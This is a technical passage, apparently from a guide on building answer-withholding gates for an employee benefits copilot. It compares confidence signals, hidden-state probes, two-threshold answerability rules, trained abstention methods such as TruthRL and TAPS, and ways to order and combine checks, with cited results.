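Neither agreement nor semantic entropy can detect an error that the model repeats. If all ten answers wrongly give the age limit as 21, agreement is 100 per cent and the entropy is 0, just as they would be if all ten were right. Retrieval can make repeated errors more likely because every sample uses the same documents. If the search returns the old physiotherapy leaflet, all ten answers will probably say that the plan covers 12 sessions.

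Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers per question and called an error self-consistent if all the extra answers meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores for self-consistent errors follow almost from the definition, since an error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models, up to the 72-billion-parameter maximum they tested, made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

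Reasoning makes repeated errors a larger share of the total. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If a model gives the age limit as 21 three times and as 26 once, C is 6/12, or 0.5. With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen3. On one set of mathematics problems it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model.

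The reasoning models were also right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average, so turning reasoning off to make errors easier to detect would be a mistake. But agreement among samples may be weaker evidence that an answer is right for a reasoning model than it was for the models in the 2024 experiments.

Common misconceptions are another source of repeated errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions designed around them, and 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that use the model's hidden states. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets the answers were wrong in nearly half of the cases with full agreement.

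### Reading the model's hidden states

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues' probe uses the same logistic regression formula as the gate that combines sufficiency with confidence, but its input is the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The builder fits the probe's weights on answers marked right or wrong and leaves the language model unchanged. At run time, the probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the hidden state.

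The table compares the access and extra work each signal requires. The AUROC figures come from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which tested five of the signals on 200 problems with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | Token probabilities | None | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short call | 0.67 |
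| P(True) | Probabilities of two words | One short call | 0.72 |
| P(IK), trained | Model weights | Almost none | – |
| Agreement between five samples | Text only | Five drafts | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | About ten drafts and their comparison | – |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states | Almost none | 0.95 |

The probe was less reliable across models than the table suggests, with an AUROC of 0.67 on a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.76 on a 14-billion one and 0.98 on a 72-billion one. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar probe, which scored below semantic entropy even on the kinds of question it was trained on and did worse still on new kinds. A probe, like the intent classifier, therefore needs new labelled examples when the copilot's scope grows.

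Probes did better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, but not as well as on errors that varied. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of question, the probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors.

### A wrong answer and an unanswerable question

Even with a perfect estimate of these scores, the gate may be unable to recognise a question that has no answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Most of them answered 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the public SelfAware dataset, whose unanswerable questions have no definite answer. Wagner then split the answerable questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.

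Wagner trained simple classifiers of the same type separately on the model's output confidence and on its hidden state at the end of the question. Output confidence consisted of the mean token log-probability and the uncertainty over the first token. The classifiers had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | Output confidence: right or wrong | Output confidence: answerable or not | Hidden state: right or wrong | Hidden state: answerable or not |
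|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Output confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in four of the models, but it barely detected unanswerable questions in any of them. On a standardised scale, Gemma's average confidence was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A threshold strict enough to block answers to unanswerable questions would also block many right answers. The answerability score from the hidden state averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups, so it separated out the unanswerable questions but did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

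The scores of 0.97 to 0.99 overstate what the hidden states contribute. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical and use different words from the answerable ones. A classifier given only which words each question contained, and no language model, scored 0.87. Wagner also tested the Gemma probe on questions about real and invented countries, which share no vocabulary with SelfAware's philosophical questions, and it scored 0.76. Some signal beyond word choice therefore transfers to the new questions, but much less than the main result suggests.

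Asking the model directly whether it could answer the question correctly helped in some cases. In Wagner's tests, the probability of "yes" detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the Qwen models.

For a copilot that answers from documents, "unanswerable" usually means that the documents don't contain the answer. The question about hearing aids, for example, has a definite answer that the company hasn't written down. SelfAware doesn't test such cases, so Wagner's probe can't replace the sufficiency check. The probe's results are more relevant to questions with a false premise.

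### Questions with a false premise

Wagner's second test used CREPE, a set of questions people had asked on a Reddit forum. About a quarter of the questions in the full set rest on a false assumption, and Wagner drew 500 of these and 500 without one. Both kinds come from the same forum and period, so word choice was a much weaker signal, scoring only 0.59.

Output confidence was almost useless here, scoring 0.50 to 0.58. Wagner's probes of the hidden states scored 0.69 to 0.78, depending on the model and the probe's design. Asking the model whether the question rested on a false premise scored at best 0.67, and one Qwen model did worse than guessing because it rated nearly every question as sound.

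Wagner set thresholds meant to let through at most 15 per cent of the false-premise questions. On the four models that met this limit, even with the better signal, the gate allowed answers to only 9 to 25 per cent of the sound questions in the test data.

A simple instruction to look for false premises also worked badly. Wagner tested Llama 3.1 (8B) on 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, with and without an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without the instruction, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. With it, the model challenged 74 per cent of them but also 57 per cent of the sound questions, in one case claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 (7B) challenged 76 per cent of the false premises and 78 per cent of the sound questions.

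Llama was more selective when only the questions flagged by the probe received the instruction. It then challenged 42 per cent of the false premises and 14 per cent of the sound questions. The test had equal numbers of each, so three in four challenges were justified. If only a quarter of questions had a false premise, as in the full CREPE set, about half of the challenges would be mistaken. Employees probably ask questions with false premises even less often, which would make the share of mistaken challenges higher.

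A model can be right to challenge a question's premise and still give a wrong correction. When Llama received the instruction for every question, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47 per cent of the false-premise questions. The true share may be higher, because the check missed some corrections with unusual wording.

### Two thresholds

Since correctness and answerability call for different signals, Wagner proposes a separate threshold for each. The gate releases an answer only if

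A ≥ τ_A and C ≥ τ_C

where A is the answerability score, C is the confidence in the answer, and τ_A and τ_C are their thresholds. The answerability score can come from a hidden-state probe or from asking the model directly.

Wagner set two limits on SelfAware and checked them on data not used to choose the thresholds. The gate could answer at most 15 per cent of the unanswerable questions and release at most 50 per cent of the wrong answers to answerable ones. With Llama 3.1 (8B), there were only 16 right answers. The two-threshold rule met both limits and kept 12 of them (75 per cent), while a single threshold on output confidence kept 5 (31 per cent).

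The 50 per cent limit is very loose. Llama got 42 per cent of the answerable questions right. If the gate kept three quarters of those answers and released half of the wrong ones, nearly half of the released answers to answerable questions would be wrong. The gate did better on the data used to check the limits, where it released 3 of 18 wrong answers. But no model met a stricter limit with the two-threshold rule, partly because there were so few wrong answers to check.

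The rule also failed to meet the limits on the three smallest models. At 14 billion parameters it met them but kept only 8 of 17 right answers. A trained combination of the two scores did slightly better on Llama, keeping 13 of the 16 right answers, but it failed at 14 billion. Two thresholds have the advantage that maintainers can see which score stopped an answer. A low answerability score suggests a problem with the question, and low confidence suggests a problem with the draft.

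### Working without hidden states

Builders who use a closed model through an API can't probe its hidden states. Wagner's experiments also don't show whether the closed model's output confidence would miss unanswerable questions as badly as it did in the five models tested, because none of those had more than 14 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter result in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* concerns only whether answers are right. A builder can test the closed model by comparing its confidence scores on three groups of labelled questions: those it answers correctly, those it gets wrong and those it shouldn't answer.

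Sampling is the most direct substitute because it needs only the model's text output. The gate can draw two or three extra answers first and sample more only if they differ. This saves calls on easy questions but can't catch an error that the model repeats in every answer.

A second model from another developer can catch some of the errors that the first model repeats consistently. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6 per cent of those questions. If the two models disagree, the gate can send the question to a stronger checker or a person. For a benefits copilot, both models should receive the same passages, although they may then both repeat an error from an outdated document.

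Another option is to give the question and the closed model's answer to a second, open model, and use a probe on the open model's hidden states to estimate whether the answer is right. Tan and colleagues tried this with science questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered. On self-consistent errors, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen's own states. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.81.

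Tan and colleagues' experiments used answers from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so a small open model may be much less effective at finding a leading commercial model's mistakes. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of a related bias when a builder scores a closed model's text with an open model's token probabilities. The score reflects the open model's uncertainty, which may come from differences in style or knowledge between the two models.

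A copilot with its own documents can handle false premises better by checking them against those documents than by relying on any of these scores. If an employee asks how to claim the childcare allowance, a language model can extract the assumption that the company offers one. The gate can then search the documents for that assumption and run it through the support checker like any other claim. If no document supports it, the gate can withhold the answer without having to show that the allowance doesn't exist.

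## Leaving the decision to the model or to a separate layer

All the checks described so far work from outside the copilot's model. A builder can instead prompt or train the model to say when it doesn't know. This design needs no second component, and the model can explain what is missing, which a confidence score doesn't show. If an employee asks about hearing aids, the model could reply that the plan documents cover hearing tests but don't mention hearing aids.

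In the other design, the model answers every question and a separate selector decides which answers to release. The builder can change coverage by moving a threshold, so the same model can serve a strict benefits copilot and a more permissive research assistant. A selector also works with a closed model that the builder can't train. But the copilot must write a full draft for every question, and someone has to maintain the selector.

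### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Models tend to guess partly because developers choose and train them using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, proves that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a false statement.

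A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the expected score for two answers, one a poor guess and the other fairly safe.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 30% likely to be right | Expected score if 80% likely to be right | Answering pays above |
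|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher by two percentage points. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0, which is higher than both.

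### Training a model to abstain

R-Tuning, an early method, teaches abstention with worked examples. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version that samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is right, labels "I don't know" as the correct reply. The labels describe what one version of a model could answer, so the builder has to collect them again for a new model. The training can also make a model far too cautious. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B got 22.7 per cent of questions right before R-Tuning and 9.8 per cent after.

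TruthRL, the method Wei and colleagues propose, uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The model becomes more likely to give responses with a positive advantage. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If the builder scored both as −1, neither would have an advantage, and the model would not learn to prefer abstaining. With TruthRL's rewards the mean is −0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group contains a right answer and an abstention, the mean is +0.5 and the abstention has a negative advantage. The same rewards therefore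 discourage abstaining on questions that the model can answer.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 (8B) with retrieved documents, averaged over four question sets. All figures are percentages. The last column is the risk, calculated from the other columns.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7 | 8.2 | 54.1 | 58.9 |
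| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 11.1 | 48.8 | 54.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as wrong | 52.2 | 0.1 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 36.8 | 18.8 | 29.7 |

Training for accuracy alone produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL was about 8 points less accurate but removed well over half of the wrong answers. A risk of 30 per cent would still be far too high for a benefits copilot, although these questions were harder than most that employees ask. TruthRL's rewards also favour answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, which is a low standard for telling someone what their insurance covers.

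### How well models abstain unaided

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of models without a separate gate. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, and others rested on false premises, omitted necessary details, depended on personal opinion or concerned events after the model's training. One question asks for a dog's drug dose at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

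No model did well on every dataset. Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset but almost none in another, which consisted of medical questions with missing details. Size made little difference, since Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time, so slight differences between models mean little.

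Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, but this was measured on only two open reasoning models, each compared with the ordinary model it was built from. Giving one of them a longer reasoning budget raised its accuracy on answerable questions, while its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. In EnterpriseRAG, reasoning helped a Qwen3 model, so the effect probably depends on the model and the task.

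A model's reasoning often includes doubts that its final answer leaves out. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or impossible conditions and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The best model, Qwen3-14B, did so on 54 per cent of the flawed problems, and the worst on 17 per cent. In one case, a model calculated the price of an appliance by inventing a $9.99 handling charge. In others, the models repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

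Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could abstain correctly. By the end of the reasoning, simple probes of the hidden states could distinguish flawed problems from sound ones more than 80 per cent of the time for most of the models. The researchers used such a probe to detect when a problem looked unanswerable, then steered the model towards abstaining. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose to 78 per cent, and its accuracy on sound problems fell by only 1.5 points. Because the improvement came from an added monitor, this method is closer to a separate layer than to unaided abstention.

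The wording of a question also affects whether a model abstains. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and asked six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters about them. The models failed to abstain 16 per cent of the time on average when asked whether such a thing existed, compared with 33 per cent when asked what it meant. Failure rates ranged from 7 per cent for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 73 per cent for Gemma 3 (12B). Models that abstained often on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low failure rate may partly reflect general caution. Employees usually ask the riskier kind of question. For example, someone who has misremembered the name of a dental plan will ask what it covers, not whether it exists.

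Strong general knowledge doesn't guarantee abstention either. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 57 per cent accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the highest score of any model up to then. But according to Live in the Future, a technology website, the model was wrong nearly nine times in ten when a question went beyond what it knew. If that figure covers every question it failed to answer correctly, it abstained on only about one question in twenty. gpt-5-thinking-mini, from the same developer, abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions, so abstention can vary widely even among one developer's models. Builders should therefore measure it again whenever they change models.

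### Telling the model what an error costs

If models adjusted their caution to instructions, a builder could control coverage through the prompt and would have less need for a selector. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and varying it from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure. The models still answered almost every question, including those in HLE, a set of extremely difficult exam questions. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

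The researchers then had a program make the decision instead of the models. It compared each model's stated confidence with the break-even point, λ/(1 + λ) for a penalty of λ, and withheld the answer if the confidence was lower. At penalties of 10 or more, this improved the HLE scores of all ten models listed. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The program's rule was right, but the models' stated confidence was much too high, so all ten scores stayed below the zero they would have received for never answering.

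Larger commercial models responded somewhat better in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. The results may differ from those of Wang and colleagues because most of the models in that test were smaller or open, or because the questions were different. All four models still answered too often, and each scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points.

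Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple outside check. The model answered twice, another call judged whether the answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they weren't. This raised all four models' scores at every penalty above zero. When no penalty was stated, it reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. A developer can reasonably tell a model that errors will be penalized, but shouldn't expect a particular wording to produce a particular error rate.

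### Comparing the designs at the same coverage

A trained model and a selector are hard to compare if they answer different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues address this problem in the study that includes the two imaginary models described earlier. They point out that any single score must assign a value to an abstention. Accuracy over all questions counts it as a wrong answer. The share of questions answered wrongly counts it as a right one, so a model can improve that score by abstaining at random. Accuracy minus errors puts an abstention halfway between the two.

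They compare risk at matched coverage instead. If the trained model answers 727 of 1,000 questions, the selector releases its own 727 highest-scoring answers, and the design with fewer errors among them is better at that coverage. The earlier formula for risk assumed that the drafts stay the same, but training also changes the drafts. The full version has an extra term:

r = r₀/c − G − ((1 − c)/c)q

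The symbols r₀, c and q mean the same as before, and r₀ and q are both based on the original model's answers. G, the improvement in answering, is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, r₀ was about 40 per cent. TruthRL answered 72.7 per cent of the questions with a risk of 16.2 per cent, while a selector using semantic entropy on the original model had a risk of 22.1 per cent at the same coverage. The two were about equally good at choosing which questions to decline, since the original model would have got 86.2 per cent of TruthRL's declined questions wrong, compared with 86.8 per cent of the selector's. TruthRL's whole advantage came from G, which was 6.1 points.

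The pattern held on average across three models and three question sets, with q at 84.3 per cent for TruthRL and 84.6 per cent for semantic entropy. Training improved the models' answers, but the models were no better than a good selector at deciding which ones to withhold.

This led Zhang and colleagues to develop TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). The first stage trains the model only to answer correctly, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The second adds a separate selector. The table compares the average risk, in per cent, of TAPS and three methods that train the model to abstain. The third of these, UCPO, resembles TruthRL, but during training it recalculates the credit for abstaining to stop the model from settling into a narrow range of answer rates. Both selectors in the table use a hidden-state probe.

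| Coverage set by | That method's risk | Selector on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 24.77 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL, average of three reward settings | 27.45 | 31.37 | 25.96 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 26.14 | 22.55 |

TAPS beat R-Tuning by 8.1 percentage points and UCPO by 9.4, and a selector beat both methods even without accuracy training. Its 1.5-point lead over TruthRL is much less certain. TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average lead came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points ahead. On the other two models it was 0.3 points behind. TAPS therefore seems roughly equal to TruthRL, while keeping the coverage adjustable.

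That adjustability matters because retraining is a poor way to control coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. In a further test, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in coverage, but raising it further changed coverage little and in no consistent direction. A benefits office therefore couldn't rely on changing the reward to make its copilot stricter on pension questions.

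A builder who uses TAPS should refit or retest the selector after fine-tuning a copilot, even if the answers have clearly improved. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama 3.1 (8B). The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after the training.

The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered short factual questions from memory. Zhang and colleagues name retrieval-augmented answering as a next step. There is so far no direct evidence that the two designs would compare the same way in a copilot that works from documents.

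### A selector on unfamiliar questions

The case for a separate selector also depends on whether it works on the copilot's real questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared both designs on Qwen3-14B. Their selector, a second copy of the model lightly retrained on 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions, judged whether a proposed answer was right. The baseline was the original model's P(True) score, calibrated on marked answers.

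At a required confidence of τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ, and abstaining earned 0. The score is therefore positive only if the share of released answers that are right exceeds τ. The table shows score and coverage averaged over required confidences of 0.65 and 0.85, and risk calculated from the pooled released answers.

| Questions | Method | Coverage | Risk | Score |
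|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | P(True) | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the trained selector released one and a half times as many answers as the baseline and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, a set of questions based on web searches, it beat the baseline but did worse than never answering. At a required confidence of 0.85, 34 per cent of its released answers were wrong, more than twice the 15 per cent that setting allows. The selector still ranked NQ-Open answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for the baseline. But Terven and colleagues had calibrated its scores on TriviaQA alone, and the calibration didn't hold on NQ-Open.

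Strict marking explains part of the poor result. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed wording, and a partial review found 19 NQ-Open answers that were right but marked wrong. Correcting them brought the selector's score close to zero (−0.004), which still did not show that the selector was useful. A benefits office that bought a selector tested on trivia could have the same problem, so it would have to check the scores against its own marked answers.

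The trained-in design gave no clear result in this study. Terven and colleagues tried three changes to reinforcement learning. Each raised the average score on TriviaQA, but the effects varied so much between training runs that all three could have been due to chance. One possible obstacle is how the method compares responses within a group. If all eight sampled responses attempt an answer, a higher penalty lowers every reward equally, and subtracting the group average removes the penalty. The model therefore gets a direct signal from the penalty only if some of its responses already abstain. The experiment used only 504 training questions, so it doesn't show that a larger effort would fail, and TruthRL's results suggest that one can succeed. Reinforcement learning also took longer, with 23.7 hours for 12 runs compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs.

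### Choosing a design

For most copilots, the separate layer should make the final decision. Many builders use a commercial model that they can't train to abstain, and its behaviour may change with the next version. With a separate layer, they can replace the model, retest the selector and adjust the threshold. They can also set different thresholds for different topics, which is useful if a wrong answer about a pension transfer does more harm than one about the gym subsidy.

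Trained abstention is more attractive if the builder controls the model, the questions users ask change little and one level of caution suits every use. A small model on a device without a network connection might be an example, because it may have no spare computing power for a second model or repeated drafts, though a hidden-state probe would remove much of that advantage. The training questions should come with retrieved documents, as in TruthRL's retrieval tests. A model that has learned only the limits of its memory may decline a question that the documents answer, or answer from memory when the documents contain no answer.

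The model's ability to explain itself is worth keeping in either design. A builder can tell the model to say when the passages don't answer a question, and to answer any part they do support. A similar system prompt raised abstention in AbstentionBench without much increase in needless abstentions. With such an instruction, the benefits copilot could reply that the plan covers eight physiotherapy sessions but that the documents don't mention home visits. The gate would check this reply like any other draft.

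Using both designs limits coverage, because the selector can't release an answer that the model never wrote. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL model, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of three question sets, but it could never exceed TruthRL's own coverage. The builder therefore has less control over coverage when the model is very cautious. The gate should log the model's own abstentions separately from the answers the selector withheld, so that maintainers can see which component to adjust.

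A builder who has both a trained model and a selector can compare them on the same marked questions. Suppose 673 benefits questions pass the sufficiency check, and the trained model answers 560 of them with 30 errors. The builder can rank the other system's 673 drafts by confidence, take the top 560 and count the errors. If there are 45, the trained model is better at that coverage, but this may be because it writes better answers. Training the other system's model for accuracy and refitting its selector might then close the gap, and the builder could still adjust the coverage.

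## Combining the checks and setting the thresholds

A complete gate for the benefits copilot has four checks: scope, sufficiency of the documents, support for the draft, and confidence. The builder can run them in sequence and withhold the answer as soon as one fails, or run them all and combine their scores in a single model to make the decision. Running the checks in sequence saves work. In the benefits log, the scope and sufficiency checks stop 327 of the 1,000 questions, so the copilot drafts only 673 answers.

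### Order, cost and delay

It seems natural to run the cheapest check first, but this can waste money. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that the builder should run the checks in increasing order of

c / (1 − p)

where c is the cost of a check and p is the share of questions that pass it. Suppose one check costs 1 unit and rejects 2 per cent of questions, and another costs 4 units and rejects 25 per cent. Their ratios are 50 and 16, so the more expensive check should go first. The average cost is then 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 4.75 units, compared with 1 + 0.98 × 4 = 4.92 units in the other order.

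The proof compares two neighbouring checks, A and B. The average total is c_A + p_A c_B if A runs first and c_B + p_B c_A if B runs first. The first sum is smaller exactly when A has the smaller ratio c/(1 − p), so swapping neighbours until the ratios are in increasing order gives the lowest total. In 500 simulated pipelines of 50 filters each, this order never had a higher total than sorting by cost or by pass rate. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of research on testing in stages, gives the same ratio for tests that must all succeed.

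The proof assumes that the checks reject questions independently. A copilot also limits how they can be reordered, because the sufficiency check needs documents and the support check needs a draft. The ratio is most useful for checks that could run at the same point, such as a support checker and a confidence score for the same draft.

vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, published measured delays for a sequence called HaluGate. A small classifier takes 12 milliseconds to judge whether a question needs fact-checking at all. If it does, a second model marks unsupported words in the answer and a third compares them with the source. The median delay for all the steps is 76 milliseconds, against 2 to 5 seconds for GPT-4 as a judge. When 35 per cent of questions need no check, vLLM reports an "efficiency gain" of 72.2 per cent from the classifier, but the saving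 in time is smaller. With a detector that takes 125 milliseconds, the average falls from 125 to about 93 milliseconds, or by a quarter.

Stopping early helps only when a draft fails a check, so a user who receives an answer has waited for every check in the sequence. If the support checker takes 0.6 seconds and repeated sampling takes 2, running them at the same time shortens the wait from 2.6 seconds to 2, but the builder then pays to run both on every draft.

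According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a cheap first stage in a cascade saves money if the share of cases it settles is greater than its cost divided by the cost of the next stage. At the prices given earlier for Jev and GPT-6 Astra, Jev would need to settle only about 0.6 per cent of the claims to break even.

With three stages, this test can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, stage A settles 10 per cent of cases, including some that stage B would have passed on to stage C. The stages cost 1, 2 and 100 units, so A fails the test because 10 per cent is less than 1/2. Yet removing A would raise the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units, because twice as many cases would reach C. The builder should therefore compare the cost of the whole sequence with and without a stage, and repeat the comparison if the share of cases that stage settles changes.

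### How false withholding adds up

When checks run in sequence, a good answer has to pass all of them. If four independent checks each stop 5 per cent of good answers, together they stop 18.5 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴). The benefits copilot would lose about 117 of its 630 right answers, although each check looks harmless when tested alone. To keep the total loss to 5 per cent, each check could stop only about 1.3 per cent of good answers.

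Real checks are rarely independent. Together, the four could stop anywhere from 5 per cent of good answers, if they all stopped the same ones, to 20 per cent, if they never overlapped. But checks that share a weakness also let the same errors through. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an assistant that answers business questions by querying a database. One gate inspects the query before it runs and another inspects the result, but both rely on the same definitions of the company's measures, so a mistake in a definition can get past both. The gates rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed them in development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a later validation.

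The builder can reduce false withholding by having the gate withhold an answer only when two checks flag it. Suppose two independent checks each flag 5 per cent of good answers and miss 20 per cent of wrong ones.

| Rule | Good answers stopped | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can withhold | 9.75% | 4% |
| Both checks must object | 0.25% | 36% |

HaluGate partly uses the second rule, removing a mark if the third model finds that the source supports the marked words. The rule suits a check that rejects many sound answers, as gpt-6-sol did in the earlier comparison of support checkers. For a pension transfer, where a missed error could cost an employee a lot of money, either check alone should be able to withhold the answer.

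### One score from several checks

The logistic regression that Joren and colleagues used for sufficiency and confidence can also take the scores from the other checks. A strong score on one check can compensate for a slightly weak score on another, so some good answers get through that would be blocked if the checks were applied one after another. But all the checks have to run before the regression can produce a result. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and then asked the model five times whether the answer was right, which is far too slow for most live copilots.

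Letting one score compensate for another is dangerous if the wrong score has the most weight. *AB-RAG* (2026) combines the model's certainty, the similarity between the answer and the evidence, and the spread of search scores across passages. It gives most of the weight to the model's certainty and only a little to the evidence. With such weights, high certainty in an age limit of 21 could outweigh a schedule that lists 19. Similarity wouldn't help much, since the two versions of the sentence differ by one number.

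The gain from combining scores can also be very small. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used logistic regression to combine several confidence scores for each output. On new data, the combination had a higher AUROC in 23 of 34 cases, but the average gain was 0.004. In one case with little data, the AUROC fell by 0.154 because the weights overfitted the sample. Joren and colleagues probably gained more because a sufficiency label adds information about the documents, whereas Kotte's scores all came from the model's output.

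A copilot that may answer only from its documents should treat scope, access rights and sufficiency as separate requirements that no other score can override. The same applies to support for amounts, dates and conditions. A combined score is more useful for the remaining decisions, such as weighing borderline support for a minor claim against the model's confidence. Keeping answerability separate from confidence also preserves the two-threshold rule described earlier.

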